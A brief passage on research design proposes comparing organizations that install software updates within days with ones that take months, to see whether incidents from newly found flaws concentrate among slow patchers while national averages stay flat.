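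Researchers could also compare organizations that install updates within days with similar ones that take months. If attackers are using newly found flaws and quick updates are blocking them, incidents should rise mainly among the slow organizations, even while the national average stays flat.
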